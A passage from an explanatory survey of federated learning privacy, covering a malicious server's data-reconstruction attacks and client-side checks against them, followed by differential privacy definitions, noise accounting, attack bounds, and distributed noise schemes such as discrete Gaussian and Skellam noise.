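*ARES* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines this idea with a stronger reconstruction method. Many earlier attacks inserted an extra layer at the front of the model, because a fully connected layer reveals only its direct input. ARES keeps the agreed architecture and changes only the parameters. It uses a fully connected layer already in the network to isolate the features of individual images, then reconstructs the images from those features. Many images could produce the same features, so ARES searches for one that can be described with few numbers.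 This works because natural images compress well.

ARES scored 92.3 decibels against one client's batch of 32 CIFAR-10 images. The best earlier attack tested scored 28.5, even with access to some of the training data, which ARES does not need. For a batch of 256, ARES scored 37.1 and the earlier attack scored 27.1. The networks had only four layers.

To test the attack under secure aggregation, Gong and colleagues sent each of ten clients a different model, so that the gradients needed for reconstruction did not mix. The average reconstruction score was 53.7 decibels for 320 images in total and 51.9 for 640. These averages indicate serious leakage, but they don't show how many images the server recovered. The average would be about 53.5 even if half the images scored 95 decibels and the other half were reconstructed very poorly, at 12.

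The method for keeping clients apart may also be hard to extend to large cohorts. It gives each client its own filters in a convolutional layer, so at three filters per client, for example, 1,000 clients would need 3,000 filters. The method by Pasquini and colleagues does not have this limit because it isolates one target at a time.

### Filling the cohort with fake clients

A server can also learn a client's update by controlling all the other clients in the round. If it controls 99 of 100 clients, it can subtract their updates from the sum to get the one genuine update. If the fake clients all send zeros, the sum is already that update.

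The security proof for the malicious-adversary version of the 2017 protocol assumes that the number of clients colluding with the server stays below a limit. A server can exceed that limit if it can register unlimited clients or select a victim together with devices it controls. A large cohort therefore protects a client only if enough of the other members are real and independent of the server.

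### What clients can check

Kerkouche and colleagues consider attacks by a malicious server less likely than passive ones, because clients can detect or prevent them and a company caught cheating could lose its reputation. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi also write that active attacks are often easy to detect. Gong and colleagues counter that clients depend on the server for the model and cannot see its internal operations.

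A client can inspect the model before training on it. Checking the architecture would reveal an inserted layer, but not attacks like ARES, which change only the parameters. Checking the parameters could catch some of these attacks. ARES, for example, gives all neurons in one layer the same weights, which ordinary training would hardly ever do. An attacker who knew about the test might be able to disguise the pattern. A heavily altered model should also make poor predictions, but this wouldn't distinguish it from an unaltered model in the first rounds, when the weights are still random.

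The inspection has to happen before the client sends an update, because the client cannot take it back. The inspection also has to run in software that the client can trust. On phones, the company that operates the server often writes the client software too. A check in that software may stop an intruder who has taken over the server, but not the company if it is the attacker.

*On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025) recommends that clients compare the models they received to detect inconsistencies. Each client computes a hash of the model it received, a short code that changes if any parameter changes, and sends it to the others. Since these messages pass through the server, clients need to sign them in a way the server cannot forge.

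In protocols with pairwise masks, clients could build this comparison into the masks. Each pair would derive its mask from the shared seed and the hash of the model. The masks would then cancel only between clients with identical models, and a server that had sent different models would get a meaningless sum.

This would stop the attack by Pasquini and colleagues and the version of ARES that Gong and colleagues tested under secure aggregation. It would not stop a server that sends the same altered model to everyone. Fake clients would also pass the check, because they can report the same hash as the victim.

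Kerkouche and colleagues also point to cryptographic protocols that let clients verify whether the server has manipulated the global model. Such a protocol can require the server to prove that the new model equals the old one plus the sum of the updates. This takes extra computation but does not reduce the model's accuracy. The proof does not detect changes the server made before the first round, unless clients can also verify the starting parameters, for example by generating them from a random seed they chose together. It also does not detect harmful updates from clients the server controls, because the server adds those updates up correctly.

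Fake clients require a different defence, such as a registry run by someone other than the server. A registry can stop the server from inventing identities, but it may not detect genuine devices that the attacker has bought or hacked. Institutions can guard against fake clients more easily than phone users can, because a few hospitals or companies can verify one another's identities and keys directly.

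Some audits do not protect clients from the server. The gradient-fingerprint test by Kuehne-Schlinkert assumes a trustworthy server, and a malicious server could use the test's requests to probe clients.

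## What does differential privacy guarantee in federated learning?

Differential privacy limits what the sum of clients' updates reveals about any one client, whereas secure aggregation only hides the individual updates. The usual method in federated learning limits how much one client can change the sum, then adds enough random noise to hide a change of that size. The strength of the protection depends on the amount of noise, the number of rounds a client joins, and whether the guarantee applies to a single record or to everything a person contributes.

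### The definition

Because of the noise, training twice on the same data produces two different models, and some models are more likely than others. Differential privacy compares these probabilities for two adjacent datasets, D and D′, which differ only in the data of one person (or one record). A training method M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

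Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The inequality must also hold with D and D′ swapped.

Suppose S contains all the models that complete "my password is" with Anna's actual password, and training without her data produces such a model once in 1,000 runs. If ε is 1 and δ is practically zero, training with her data can raise this to at most 2.7 in 1,000, because e¹ is about 2.7. If ε is 0.1, the limit is about 1.1 in 1,000. If ε is 8, e⁸ is about 2,981, so the inequality allows every run to produce such a model.

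The term δ permits small violations of the e^ε limit. The draft *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near and Darais, 2023), written for NIST, gives the extreme example of a method that picks one of n people at random and publishes their data in full. Each person has only a 1 in n chance of exposure, so the method satisfies the definition if δ is slightly above 1/n. A meaningful guarantee therefore needs a δ far smaller than 1/n. With Gaussian noise, which most federated systems use, δ accounts for rare results that are stronger evidence about a person than ε alone would allow, rather than for all-or-nothing exposure.

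Two systems with the same ε may also offer different protection because they define "adjacent" datasets differently. Some compare the dataset with one that leaves out a person's data, others with one that replaces it with someone else's. Replacement is one removal and one addition, so it can double the privacy parameters, according to *Practical and Private (Deep) Learning Without Sampling or Shuffling* (Kairouz, McMahan and colleagues, 2021).

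### One record or one person

The privacy unit is whatever differs between the two datasets. Early work on private machine learning mostly used one training example as the unit. *Learning Differentially Private Recurrent Language Models* (McMahan, Ramage and colleagues, 2017) argued that protecting single examples is not enough for a phone keyboard, where one user may contribute thousands of examples and type the same sensitive phrase several times.

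Suppose a user's home address appears in 50 messages. If each message is one record, a guarantee for one record compares training on all 50 with training on 49. To compare 50 with none, we remove the messages one at a time. When δ is zero, each removal can change the probability of any training result by a factor of up to e^ε. With an ε of 0.1 per record, the total factor can reach e⁵, or about 148. With an ε of 1, it can reach e⁵⁰, which is too large a bound to offer any meaningful protection.

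Near and Darais consider the unit of privacy in many ways more important than ε. For example, a guarantee for single taxi trips hides whether a passenger made a particular trip, but repeated trips may still make the passenger's home and workplace obvious. Near and Darais recommend starting with a guarantee that covers all of a person's data and weakening it only after checking which harms that would allow.

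FedAvg suits this stronger unit because everything on a phone affects the global model through a single update per round. Limiting that update limits the combined influence of all the phone's data. But federated systems do not always use this unit. *DP-FedLoRA* (Xu, Shrestha and colleagues, 2025) fine-tunes language models on personal devices and defines adjacent datasets as differing in at most one sample, so its ε does not directly describe the protection of a user with hundreds of messages.

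When the clients are hospitals, a guarantee for each client would hide a hospital's entire dataset. That is more than most patients need, and it requires a lot of noise when there are only a few clients. The natural unit to protect is the individual patient. Each hospital then has to limit every patient's influence during local training, because clipping the hospital's final update does not do this.

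### Adding noise to federated averaging

McMahan and colleagues' 2017 method, DP-FedAvg, changes an ordinary training round as follows:

1. The server includes each client in the round independently with probability q.
2. Each selected client trains on its own data and computes its update Δ.
3. The client clips the update to a maximum length C by multiplying it by min(1, C/‖Δ‖), where ‖Δ‖ is its length.
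4. The server adds up the clipped updates and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every parameter of the sum. The number σ is the noise multiplier.
5. The server divides the result by the expected number of clients and applies it to the global model.
6. A program called a privacy accountant adds the round to the running total of privacy loss.

If the limit C is 1, an update of (3, 4), which has length 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8). An update of (0.3, 0.4) has length 0.5, so it stays the same. Adding or removing one client therefore moves the sum by a distance of at most 1. Lowering the limit reduces the noise required but distorts more updates.

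The server divides by the expected number of clients because the actual number depends on who took part. If Anna's presence changed the divisor from 999 to 1,000, it would also slightly shrink everybody else's share of the average, and the noise would have to hide that effect too. The published algorithm divides before adding noise and scales the noise down by the same factor, which gives the same result. It can also give clients with more data a larger weight, up to a cap.

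The noise is equally strong in all directions, so an attacker can't find a direction in which Anna's update stands out. An attacker could do so when only the other clients' updates hid hers, and two possible updates became easier to tell apart as the number of parameters grew. Clipping limits the length of the whole update, however many parameters it has. With a noise multiplier of 2, the sums with and without Anna's update are therefore at most half a standard deviation of the noise apart, even if the attacker knows everyone else's update.

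*Gaussian Differential Privacy* (2019) turned this distance into a privacy measure, μ. A method is μ-GDP if telling D from D′ by its results is at least as hard as telling whether a single number came from a normal distribution with mean 0 or one with mean μ, both with standard deviation 1. One round with noise multiplier σ has μ = 1/σ (Pillutla, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, *Correlated Noise Mechanisms for Differentially Private Learning*, 2025).

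### Adding up the loss over many rounds

Each round a client joins gives an observer another noisy look at its data. The simplest way to account for this is to add up the ε values, so ten releases with an ε of 0.1 each have a total of at most 1. This overstates the loss for Gaussian noise, because random errors partly cancel and the evidence builds up more slowly. If a client joins k rounds with independent noise, the total is

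μ = √k/σ

A client that joins 16 rounds with a noise multiplier of 8 has a total μ of 4/8, or 0.5.

Many systems track privacy loss using zero-concentrated differential privacy (zCDP), which has a single parameter, ρ. Its definition uses the Rényi divergence of order α, which measures how much two probability distributions differ and puts more weight on the results where they differ most as α increases. A method M satisfies ρ-zCDP if the divergence between M(D) and M(D′) is at most ρα for every α above 1. With Gaussian noise, one round has a ρ of 1/(2σ²), and the total ρ is the sum over all rounds. The client in the example has a total ρ of 16/(2 · 64) = 0.125.

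A standard formula converts ρ into ε for any chosen δ:

ε = ρ + 2 · √(ρ · ln(1/δ))

With ρ at 0.125 and δ at 0.00001, this formula gives an ε of 2.5. The exact curve for Gaussian noise with a μ of 0.5 gives about 2.0 at the same δ. Both values describe the same training run, but the formula is less precise. Reported values of ε can therefore fall when somebody improves the accounting, even though the model has not changed.

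Random selection lowers the total further. If the observer doesn't know which rounds Anna joined, most of the results it examines contain nothing about her. This effect, called privacy amplification by sampling, reduces the ε of a round roughly in proportion to the share of clients selected. McMahan and colleagues calculated these upper limits on ε for a noise multiplier of 1, with δ slightly below one divided by the number of users:

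| Users | Expected cohort | After 1,000 rounds | After 10,000 rounds | After 1 million rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1,000 | 1.28 | 1.39 | 8.13 |
| 1 million | 10,000 | 3.06 | 8.49 | 187.01 |
| 1 billion | 1,000 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.88 |

If 1,000 of a million users take part in each of 10,000 rounds, each user takes part ten times on average. Increasing the cohort to 10,000 users per round raises this to 100 times and makes ε six times as high. But the larger cohort also spreads the same noise over ten times as many updates, so a developer could raise the noise multiplier and still get a more accurate average update.

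### When the server cannot select clients at random

Amplification requires that the server can select any client in any round with a known probability, and that the observer doesn't learn which clients it selected. The first condition is rarely met with phones, because the available group changes with the time of day and the server has to work with whichever devices have connected. Kairouz and colleagues therefore call uniform sampling potentially infeasible in federated learning. Daly and colleagues write that even in Google's newer system, which collects all the encrypted data before training, the operator can see which uploads each round uses. They add that hiding this would improve the provable guarantee.

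Without amplification, a client's total privacy loss can still be low if it joins only a few rounds and the noise multiplier is high. But independent noise accumulates in the model, so after 1,000 rounds the parameters contain the sum of 1,000 random draws. Kairouz and colleagues addressed this with DP-FTRL (differentially private follow-the-regularised-leader), which correlates the noise across rounds so that later noise cancels part of the earlier noise.

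For example, suppose the server adds noise to the model in two rounds, using independent random draws z₁ and z₂, each with a variance of 1. If it adds z₁ in the first round and z₂ in the second, the model ends up with noise z₁ + z₂, which has a variance of 2. If it instead adds z₂ − z₁/2 in the second round, the model ends up with noise z₂ + z₁/2, which has a variance of only 1.25.

The correlation also helps an attacker. Suppose Anna joined only the first round, with update g, and the attacker knows and subtracts everyone else's updates. The first round then leaves g + z₁, and the second leaves z₂ − z₁/2. Adding half of the first result to the second cancels z₁ and gives g/2 + z₂, a second noisy copy of Anna's update at half its size. To compensate, the server has to increase the variance of both z₁ and z₂ by 25%. The final variance is then 1.25 × 1.25, or about 1.56, which is still less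 than the 2 from independent noise with the same guarantee.

Kairouz and colleagues organised the noise as a binary tree. The server computes noisy sums for single rounds, pairs of rounds, blocks of four and so on, then builds the running total from the largest blocks available. The total after seven rounds combines rounds 1 to 4, rounds 5 and 6, and round 7, so it contains three random draws instead of seven. But each update counts towards several blocks, 11 of them in a run of 1,024 rounds, so each draw needs 11 times the variance to give the same guarantee. The total after 1,023 rounds combines ten blocks and has a variance of 110, compared with 1,023 if each round had independent noise of variance 1. Newer versions replace the tree with correlations chosen by numerical optimisation.

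DP-FTRL's guarantee holds for any order of the data, even one chosen by an adversary. It also holds when clients take several local training steps, because the server treats each client's whole update as one gradient, as *Correlated Noise Provably Beats Independent Noise for Differentially Private Learning* (2023) describes. Clipping limits the length of that update no matter how many steps produced it.

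The accounting depends on how often each client takes part and how far apart its rounds are. If Anna's two updates fall into separate blocks, she can move each block by up to C, and the squared distances sum to at most 2C². If both fall into the same block, she can move it by up to 2C, which gives 4C². In the first published version of their paper, Kairouz and colleagues overlooked that a user could contribute more than once to the same block, and they had to correct a theorem and three sets of experiments.

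Google's earlier system handled this by letting each phone contribute only once in a set period, for example once every 144 hours. Daly and colleagues explain that the time stamps of the completed rounds can then be used to work out the maximum number of times a phone could have taken part and the minimum number of rounds between its contributions. They calculate ρ for the whole training run from these two numbers, together with the noise multiplier and the pattern of correlations.

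### Why later attacks cannot weaken the guarantee

Every attack on a released model is a calculation that starts from that model. Let h be any such calculation, such as gradient matching, a membership test or a method that nobody has invented yet, and let A be a set of answers it could give. The attack gives an answer in A exactly when the model lies in some set S, namely the models for which h produces such an answer. So

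Pr[h(M(D)) ∈ A] = Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The definition covers every set S, so the attack's answers satisfy the same inequality as the model. This property, called post-processing, holds regardless of the attacker's computing power or outside knowledge, as long as the attack does not use the private data again. It also holds for an attack that makes its own random choices, because the inequality holds for each possible choice.

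Post-processing also extends the guarantee to the whole sequence of global models. The server computes each model from the previous one and the noisy sum, so a client who subtracts one model from the next recovers only the noisy sum. The total privacy budget covers all these models together, along with the final model's outputs and any fine-tuned version of it.

Anna's data also has an indirect effect, because her update changes the next global model and therefore the other clients' later updates. Clipping her own update does not limit those changes. Pillutla and colleagues prove that, with Gaussian noise, the analysis can still treat the sequence of models as fixed, because her data influences later updates only through noisy results that the observer already has and the privacy accounting already includes. For the same reason, the guarantee survives if the server sends out altered models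 that would otherwise make updates more revealing, provided that noise is still added as intended and clipping still limits the length of Anna's update, whatever its direction.

Each result published from the same data counts as a new release. If the server ran the same round twice with fresh noise and published both results, an observer could average them and halve the variance of the noise. Daly and colleagues explain that Google's newer system therefore prevents a crashed program from resuming at a round earlier than the last one it released. The same applies to trial runs, so a developer who trains 20 private models with different settings and releases all of them has to count all 20 toward the total privacy loss.

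### How well can an attacker infer membership?

Let S be the set of models for which a membership attack decides that Anna took part. The probability of a result in S is the attack's true-positive rate (TPR) if she did, and its false-positive rate (FPR) if she did not. Putting these into the definition gives

TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ

*An information theorist's tour of differential privacy* (2025) explains that the converse also holds, so the definition is equivalent to a limit on how well such a test can do.

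At an ε of 1, an attack with a false-positive rate of 1% can have a true-positive rate of at most about 2.7%. In the earlier example of 100 members among 10,000 people, an attacker who wrongly flags 99 non-members would find fewer than three members on average. The limit applies even if the attacker knows everybody else's data and every detail of the training except the random noise.

The inequality can also show that a guarantee is weak. In the tests by Bai and colleagues, one attack identified 46.8% of the members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, although all ten clients used DP-SGD. The share of members identified was 468 times the false-positive rate, so unless δ was large, ε must have been at least ln 468, or about 6.

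At an ε of 8, the right-hand side of the inequality is 2,981 times the false-positive rate, which is more than 100% if the false-positive rate is 1%. Swapping the two datasets gives a second limit, but it is 99.97%. However, a pair of numbers such as ε = 8 and δ = 0.00001 describes only one point of the guarantee. The same Gaussian noise also satisfies the definition with a lower ε and a higher δ, or the other way round, and each pair limits the attacker differently. Combining all these limits gives a single curve:

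TPR ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(FPR) + μ)

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For a false-positive rate of 1%, Φ⁻¹ is −2.33. If μ is 1, the limit is Φ(−1.33), or 9.2%.

*On Choosing the μ Parameter in Gaussian Differential Privacy* (Kulynych and Honkela, 2026) tabulates the curve and the corresponding values of ε. The fourth column shows the limit implied by ε and δ alone, for comparison.

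| μ | ε at δ = 0.00001 | Highest TPR at 1% FPR | Same, from ε and δ alone | Highest TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 3.4% | 7.4% | 0.5% |
| 1 | 4.4 | 9.2% | 81% | 1.8% |
| 1.5 | 7.1 | 20.4% | Over 99% | 5.6% |
| 2 | 10 | 37.2% | Over 99% | 13.8% |

An ε of 8 at this δ corresponds to a μ of about 1.67, which limits an attacker to a true-positive rate of about 25% at a 1% false-positive rate. That is much better than no limit, but an attacker could still identify some members with fair confidence. The curve is valid only if the method is μ-GDP, as DP-FTRL with Gaussian noise is. Methods that rely on random sampling have a somewhat different curve, which a privacy accountant can compute.

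### How well can an attacker reconstruct data?

Suppose Anna has typed a secret code that an attacker without the model would have a one-in-a-million chance of guessing. If δ is zero and ε is 5, access to the model can raise that chance to at most e⁵, or about 148, in a million.

To see why, compare training on her data with training on a dataset without it. For any particular code, the probability that the attacker names it is at most e^ε times as high with her data as without. Without her data, the model contains nothing about which code she chose, so the attacker names the right one with a probability of at most one in a million. Averaging over all the codes she might have chosen gives

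chance of reconstruction ≤ e^ε · κ

where κ is the chance of success without the model. If δ is above zero, it adds at most δ to the limit.

Balle, Cherubin and Hayes (2022) proved a general version in *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries* that also covers approximate reconstructions, such as a photograph close enough to the original by some measure. κ is then the chance that the attacker's best guess without the model would be close enough.

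Hayes, Mahloujifar and Balle (2023) derived tighter limits for noisy training in *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD*. For plain Gaussian noise, the limit is the membership curve with κ in place of the false-positive rate. With μ at 2, an attacker would have at most a 0.3% chance of learning the one-in-a-million code, compared with the 2.2% limit from the corresponding ε of 10. They also built an attack that came close to their limits, and found that an attacker could reconstruct considerably more under some training settings than under others with the same ε and δ.

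Reconstruction limits can be useful even when ε is too high to rule out membership inference, because a long secret is hard to guess to begin with. At an ε of 8, the limit for the one-in-a-million code is 0.3%. For a four-digit PIN, where κ is 1 in 10,000 if all PINs are equally likely, it is 30%. For a diagnosis with two equally likely possibilities, the simple formula gives no limit. The limit also depends on what the attacker already knows. If only the last two digits of a phone number are missing, κ is 1 in 100, and an ε of 5 is already too high for the formula to give a limit.

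### Judging a stated guarantee

A statement such as "trained with differential privacy, ε = 2" leaves out most of what a reader needs to know. Pillutla and colleagues say that every guarantee should specify the privacy unit, the meaning of "adjacent", and the version of differential privacy with its parameters. They say a complete report should also state how the developers computed the result and what access to the data they assumed, such as random sampling.

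In March 2025, NIST published its final *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, by Near, Darais and colleagues. It arranges the parts of a guarantee in a pyramid, and the 2023 draft explains that each part depends on those below it. The privacy parameters are at the top, followed by the privacy unit, the correctness of the algorithms and, at the bottom, security, access control and how the organisation collected the data. A low ε gives little protection if the software has a mistake or someone steals the original data.

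In the draft, Near and Darais describe an ε of 1 or less as a conservative choice that protects people well in most cases. Many real systems use values between 1 and 20. Near and Darais report that, in experiments, values at the upper end of this range have not always provided meaningful protection, though they may in some situations.

The draft also warns against comparing ε values that have different units or different δ values. For example, a method with a ρ of 0.1 has an ε of 1.45 at a δ of 0.01, and an ε of 4.39 at a δ of 10⁻²⁰. A company could make its guarantee look three times as strong by reporting the first pair. The draft recommends converting with a δ of 0.00001 in most cases and always publishing the original parameters so that others can convert them themselves.

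Kulynych and Honkela propose stating μ instead. Most existing advice is given in terms of ε with δ at zero, so they looked for values of μ that limit attackers equally well and arrived at μ = ε/5 as a cautious rule. By that rule, the conservative ε of 1 corresponds to a μ of 0.2, far below the values in the last three rows of the table above. They consider μ = ε/3 acceptable where very unlikely events don't matter.

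### What the guarantee does not cover

Differential privacy does not hide facts that a model can learn without a particular person's data. Near and Darais use the invented example that most people named Joe like pumpkin spice lattes. Anyone who learns this from a model can guess that a particular Joe probably likes them, whether or not he contributed data. Similarly, a medical model that links smoking to a disease reveals something about every smoker. Preventing such inferences would prevent the model from learning anything useful about people.

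A strong guarantee for each phone may not protect a secret that many people share. If 500 employees type the name of an unannounced product on their phones, the model could learn it. For a group of k clients, μ can be k times as high, so a μ of 0.1 for one phone could rise to 50 for all 500.

If differential privacy protects only single records, an attacker may still learn traits of a client's whole dataset. For example, the model could reveal that one hospital treats unusually many patients with a rare disease, because removing any single patient would hardly change that fact.

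One person's data may also be spread over several units. For example, a patient may have records at three hospitals, and somebody with a phone and a tablet may count as two clients. If each device has a μ of 0.5, the guarantee for their owner can be as weak as a μ of 1. *Subject Granular Differential Privacy in Federated Learning* (Marathe, Kanani and colleagues, 2022) presents algorithms that make the person the unit, even when their information appears in several records of one client or at several clients. Messages and photographs are a harder problem because they often contain information about other people. For example, a guarantee for Anna's phone does not cover what her friends have typed about her on theirs.

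Other releases from the same data need their own privacy assessment. If a hospital publishes exact statistics about the patients whose data it used for training, the noise in the model doesn't limit what those statistics reveal. The guarantee also doesn't cover the server's records of which devices took part, or exact measurements of how well the model fits each client's data, unless the privacy accounting includes them.

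Finally, the guarantee covers only outputs produced after the noise is added. In DP-FedAvg as described above, the server receives every clipped update before it adds noise. Clipping barely hinders reconstruction, so a curious server could attack these updates as if there were no differential privacy, even though the published model has a valid ε.

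## How can noise be added without trusting the server?

Noise protects clients from the server only if it is added before the server can read the sum. In DP-FedAvg, the server sees every clipped update before it adds noise, and with secure aggregation it would still see their exact sum. Clients can prevent this by adding noise to their own updates before sending them. If they also use secure aggregation, each client needs to add only a small share of the noise, because the server sees only the sum, which includes every client's share.

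### Who adds the noise, and how much

In central differential privacy, the server adds the noise. In local differential privacy, each client adds enough noise to protect itself even if the server sees its individual update. In distributed differential privacy, each client adds too little noise to protect itself, but the total noise in the sum of the updates protects every client.

Suppose 10,000 clients clip their updates to a length of 1, and the sum needs noise with a standard deviation of 1 in every parameter. If each client adds the same amount of independent noise, the standard deviation of the summed noise grows with the square root of the number of clients, so here it is 100 times that of one client's noise.

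| Arrangement | Noise each client adds | Noise in the sum | Noise in the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central | None | 1 | 0.0001 |
| Local | About 1 | About 100 | About 0.01 |
| Distributed | 0.01 | 1 | 0.0001 |

A client that relies on local noise must add about as much noise as the whole sum needs, because its own noise has to hide its entire update. In a model with a million parameters, an update of length 1 with equal entries has 0.001 in each. If all 10,000 clients sent this same update, each entry of the sum would be 10, which would be clearly visible under noise of 1 but not under noise of 100. A system with local noise would need 100 million clients to make the average as accurate as in the other two arrangements.

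Local noise suits simple statistics from very large populations. Google, Apple and Microsoft use it to collect usage data, according to *Scalable and Private Federated Learning Using Distributed Differential Privacy and Secure Aggregation* (2026). However, *SoK: Enhancing Cryptographic Collaborative Learning with Differential Privacy* (Capano, Böhler and Weggenmann, 2026) cites a Google system in which noise hid a signal common to a million users, even though the system received billions of reports. The paper also describes a compromise in which a trusted party shuffles the clients' messages so that the server cannot tell who sent what. For a simple count, the error then grows with the logarithm of the number of clients instead of its square root.

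Local noise protects a client whatever the server and the other clients do. Xu and colleagues use it in DP-FedLoRA, where each client clips its two LoRA matrices and adds Gaussian noise before uploading them. The server places the clients' matrices side by side instead of adding them up, then sends the result to everyone. Each client can therefore read all the others' noisy matrices, so the local noise is the only protection, and the paper's formula gives too little of it. The formula is based on a changed record moving a clipped matrix by at most the clipping limit C. But two matrices of norm C can be up to 2C apart, so the stated guarantee needs twice as much noise.

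### Noise made of whole numbers

Secure aggregation masks whole numbers from a fixed range, so clients must first scale and round their updates. Rounding can remove ordinary Gaussian noise. For example, if a client adds noise of 0.01 to the value 14, the result rounds back to 14. A finer scale preserves more of the noise, but the usual privacy proof covers the sum of the unrounded values, while the server receives a sum of values that each client rounded separately.

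Kairouz, Liu and Steinke (2021), in *The Distributed Discrete Gaussian Mechanism for Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation*, solved this by having clients round first and then add noise that consists of whole numbers. The discrete Gaussian distribution gives each whole number x a probability proportional to

e^(−x²/(2σ²))

When σ is 1, the noise is 0 about 40% of the time, 1 or −1 about 24% of the time each, and 2 or −2 about 5% of the time each.

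The sum of two discrete Gaussians is very close to a discrete Gaussian, but not identical to one. If both have a variance of 3, the probability of any result differs by at most about one part in a trillion from its probability under a single discrete Gaussian with variance 6. The match gets worse if each client's noise is small compared with a step of 1, so clients may need a finer scale.

In each round, a client does the following:

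1. It clips its update and multiplies it by a scale factor.
2. It flattens the update, which spreads large entries over all the parameters.
3. It rounds each entry at random to one of the two nearest whole numbers.
4. It adds discrete Gaussian noise.
5. It sends the result through secure aggregation.

The server receives the noisy sum, reverses the flattening and divides by the scale factor.

The random rounding keeps the sum correct on average. A value of 42.3 becomes 43 with 30% probability and 42 with 70% probability. If 1,000 clients had this value and all rounded to the nearest whole number, their sum would be 42,000 instead of 42,300.

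Rounding can also make an update longer, which requires more noise. For example, (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) has a length of 1 but can round to (1, 1, 1, 1), which has a length of 2. Clients therefore round again if the result exceeds a maximum length. With a million parameters and a clipping limit of 1, the formula from Kairouz and colleagues sets this maximum at about 5.1 for a scale factor of 100, 1.12 for 1,000 and 1.001 for 10,000. The required noise rises in the same proportion, so a scale factor of 100 requires about five times as much noise as one of 10,000.

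A finer scale takes more bits to send, because the integer range has to hold the sum of all clients' scaled updates. Suppose the scale factor is 1,000 and all 10,000 clients' updates have a 1 in the same entry. That entry of the scaled sum is 10 million. To allow for negative values as well, each client has to send 25 bits per parameter.

Flattening reduces this. The clients flip the signs of the same randomly chosen entries, then apply a fixed transformation that preserves the vector's Euclidean length. With four parameters, (1, 0, 0, 0) can become (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). With a million parameters, the entries of the flattened sum have a standard deviation of at most about 10 before scaling, or 10,000 after. A range of three standard deviations in each direction fits into 16 bits.

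A few entries may still fall outside that range and wrap around. With 16 bits, a sum of 33,000 would appear as −32,536. Wrapping makes the model less accurate but doesn't weaken the privacy guarantee, because it is applied to a sum that already contains the noise.

In tests on handwritten characters and text from the programming site Stack Overflow, Kairouz and colleagues used 16 bits per parameter and nearly matched the accuracy of central noise. With 12 bits, a model that predicts the tags of Stack Overflow posts learned only at an ε of 15.

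Their reported ε values assume that the observer does not know which clients took part in each round. Kairouz and colleagues point out that this holds for an analyst who requested the model, but usually not for the server, because it contacts the clients. The guarantee against the server is therefore weaker than the reported ε implies.

### Skellam noise

*The Skellam Mechanism for Differentially Private Federated Learning* (Agarwal, Kairouz and Liu, 2021) proposed a simpler kind of whole-number noise. A client draws two numbers from the same Poisson distribution, which describes counts such as the number of calls in an hour, and subtracts the second from the first. If it draws 7 and 5, the noise is 2.

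Sums of Poisson numbers are again Poisson, so sums of Skellam noise are exactly Skellam. To get a total variance of V, each of n clients adds noise with a variance of V/n, and no approximation error builds up. This exactness helps most when many clients each add very little noise. Standard software can also draw Poisson numbers, whereas developers may have to write their own code for the discrete Gaussian. Agarwal and colleagues warn that a naive version of that code could lead to catastrophic privacy errors.

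Skellam noise protects slightly less well than Gaussian noise with the same variance, but the difference disappears as the variance grows. With 10,000 clients and a scale factor of 1,000, the noise in the sum has a variance of one million in whole-number steps, and by the paper's bound the privacy loss is a few millionths higher than with Gaussian noise. In the experiments, Skellam noise matched the accuracy of Gaussian noise even with 10,000 clients, as long as the clients sent enough bits.

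### When clients drop out

When clients drop out, the sum lacks their share of the noise. If 2,000 of the 10,000 clients disconnect, the standard deviation of the noise falls from 1 to 0.89. The server can add the missing noise before it releases the model. This restores the guarantee against outsiders but not against the server, which has already seen the less noisy sum.

Jiang, Wang and Chen (2022), in *Taming Client Dropout and Improving Efficiency for Distributed Differential Privacy*, measured the effect using records of when real phones were available. They trained image classifiers with 100 clients, of which the server selected 16 per round. With a planned ε of 6, the actual ε was 8.6 after 150 rounds on CIFAR-10 and 7.9 after 300 rounds on CIFAR-100. Stopping training when the privacy budget ran out avoided the excess but left the models 19% to 29% worse than models trained without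 privacy.

*Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* describes a cautious solution in which each client adds enough noise to reach the target even if only the minimum number of clients finish. If secure aggregation needs at least 6,667 of the 10,000 clients to finish, each client adds noise of 0.0122 instead of 0.01. If nobody drops out, the sum has noise of 1.22, so the model is less accurate than it could be.

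Jiang and colleagues avoid the excess by letting the server remove part of the noise afterwards. Each client adds several pieces of noise, each generated from a short seed, and later reveals the seeds of the pieces that were not needed. Suppose there are four clients, the target variance is 1, and up to two clients may drop out. Each client adds pieces with variances of 1/4, 1/12 and 1/6, which sum to 1/2.

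| Clients that drop out | Variance each remaining client keeps | Variance in the sum |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/4 | 4 × 1/4 = 1 |
| 1 | 1/4 + 1/12 = 1/3 | 3 × 1/3 = 1 |
| 2 | 1/4 + 1/12 + 1/6 = 1/2 | 2 × 1/2 = 1 |

Clients also give one another shares of their seeds, so the server can still remove the excess if a client disconnects before revealing them.

A malicious server could cheat by understating how many clients dropped out. If two of the four had dropped out but the server reported none, the remaining two would reveal too many seeds, and the noise variance would fall to 1/2. To prevent this, each client signs the round number when it uploads its update. Clients reveal their seeds only after seeing a valid signature from every client that the server lists as present.

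### When clients collude

Clients that collude with the server can tell it what noise they added, so it can subtract their noise as well as their updates. Kairouz and colleagues therefore count only the noise from trustworthy clients in their guarantee. The table shows how much noise is left in the example and what would restore a standard deviation of 1.

| Honest clients remaining | Noise that still protects them | Noise each client needs to add instead | Noise in the sum if all 10,000 are honest and stay |
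|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 8,000 | 0.89 | 0.011 | 1.12 |
| 5,000 | 0.71 | 0.014 | 1.41 |
| 1,000 | 0.32 | 0.032 | 3.16 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 1 | 100 |

Clients can therefore make up for losing half of the noise from honest clients by adding fairly little extra noise. In the last row, a client that trusts nobody else has to add as much noise as in local differential privacy.

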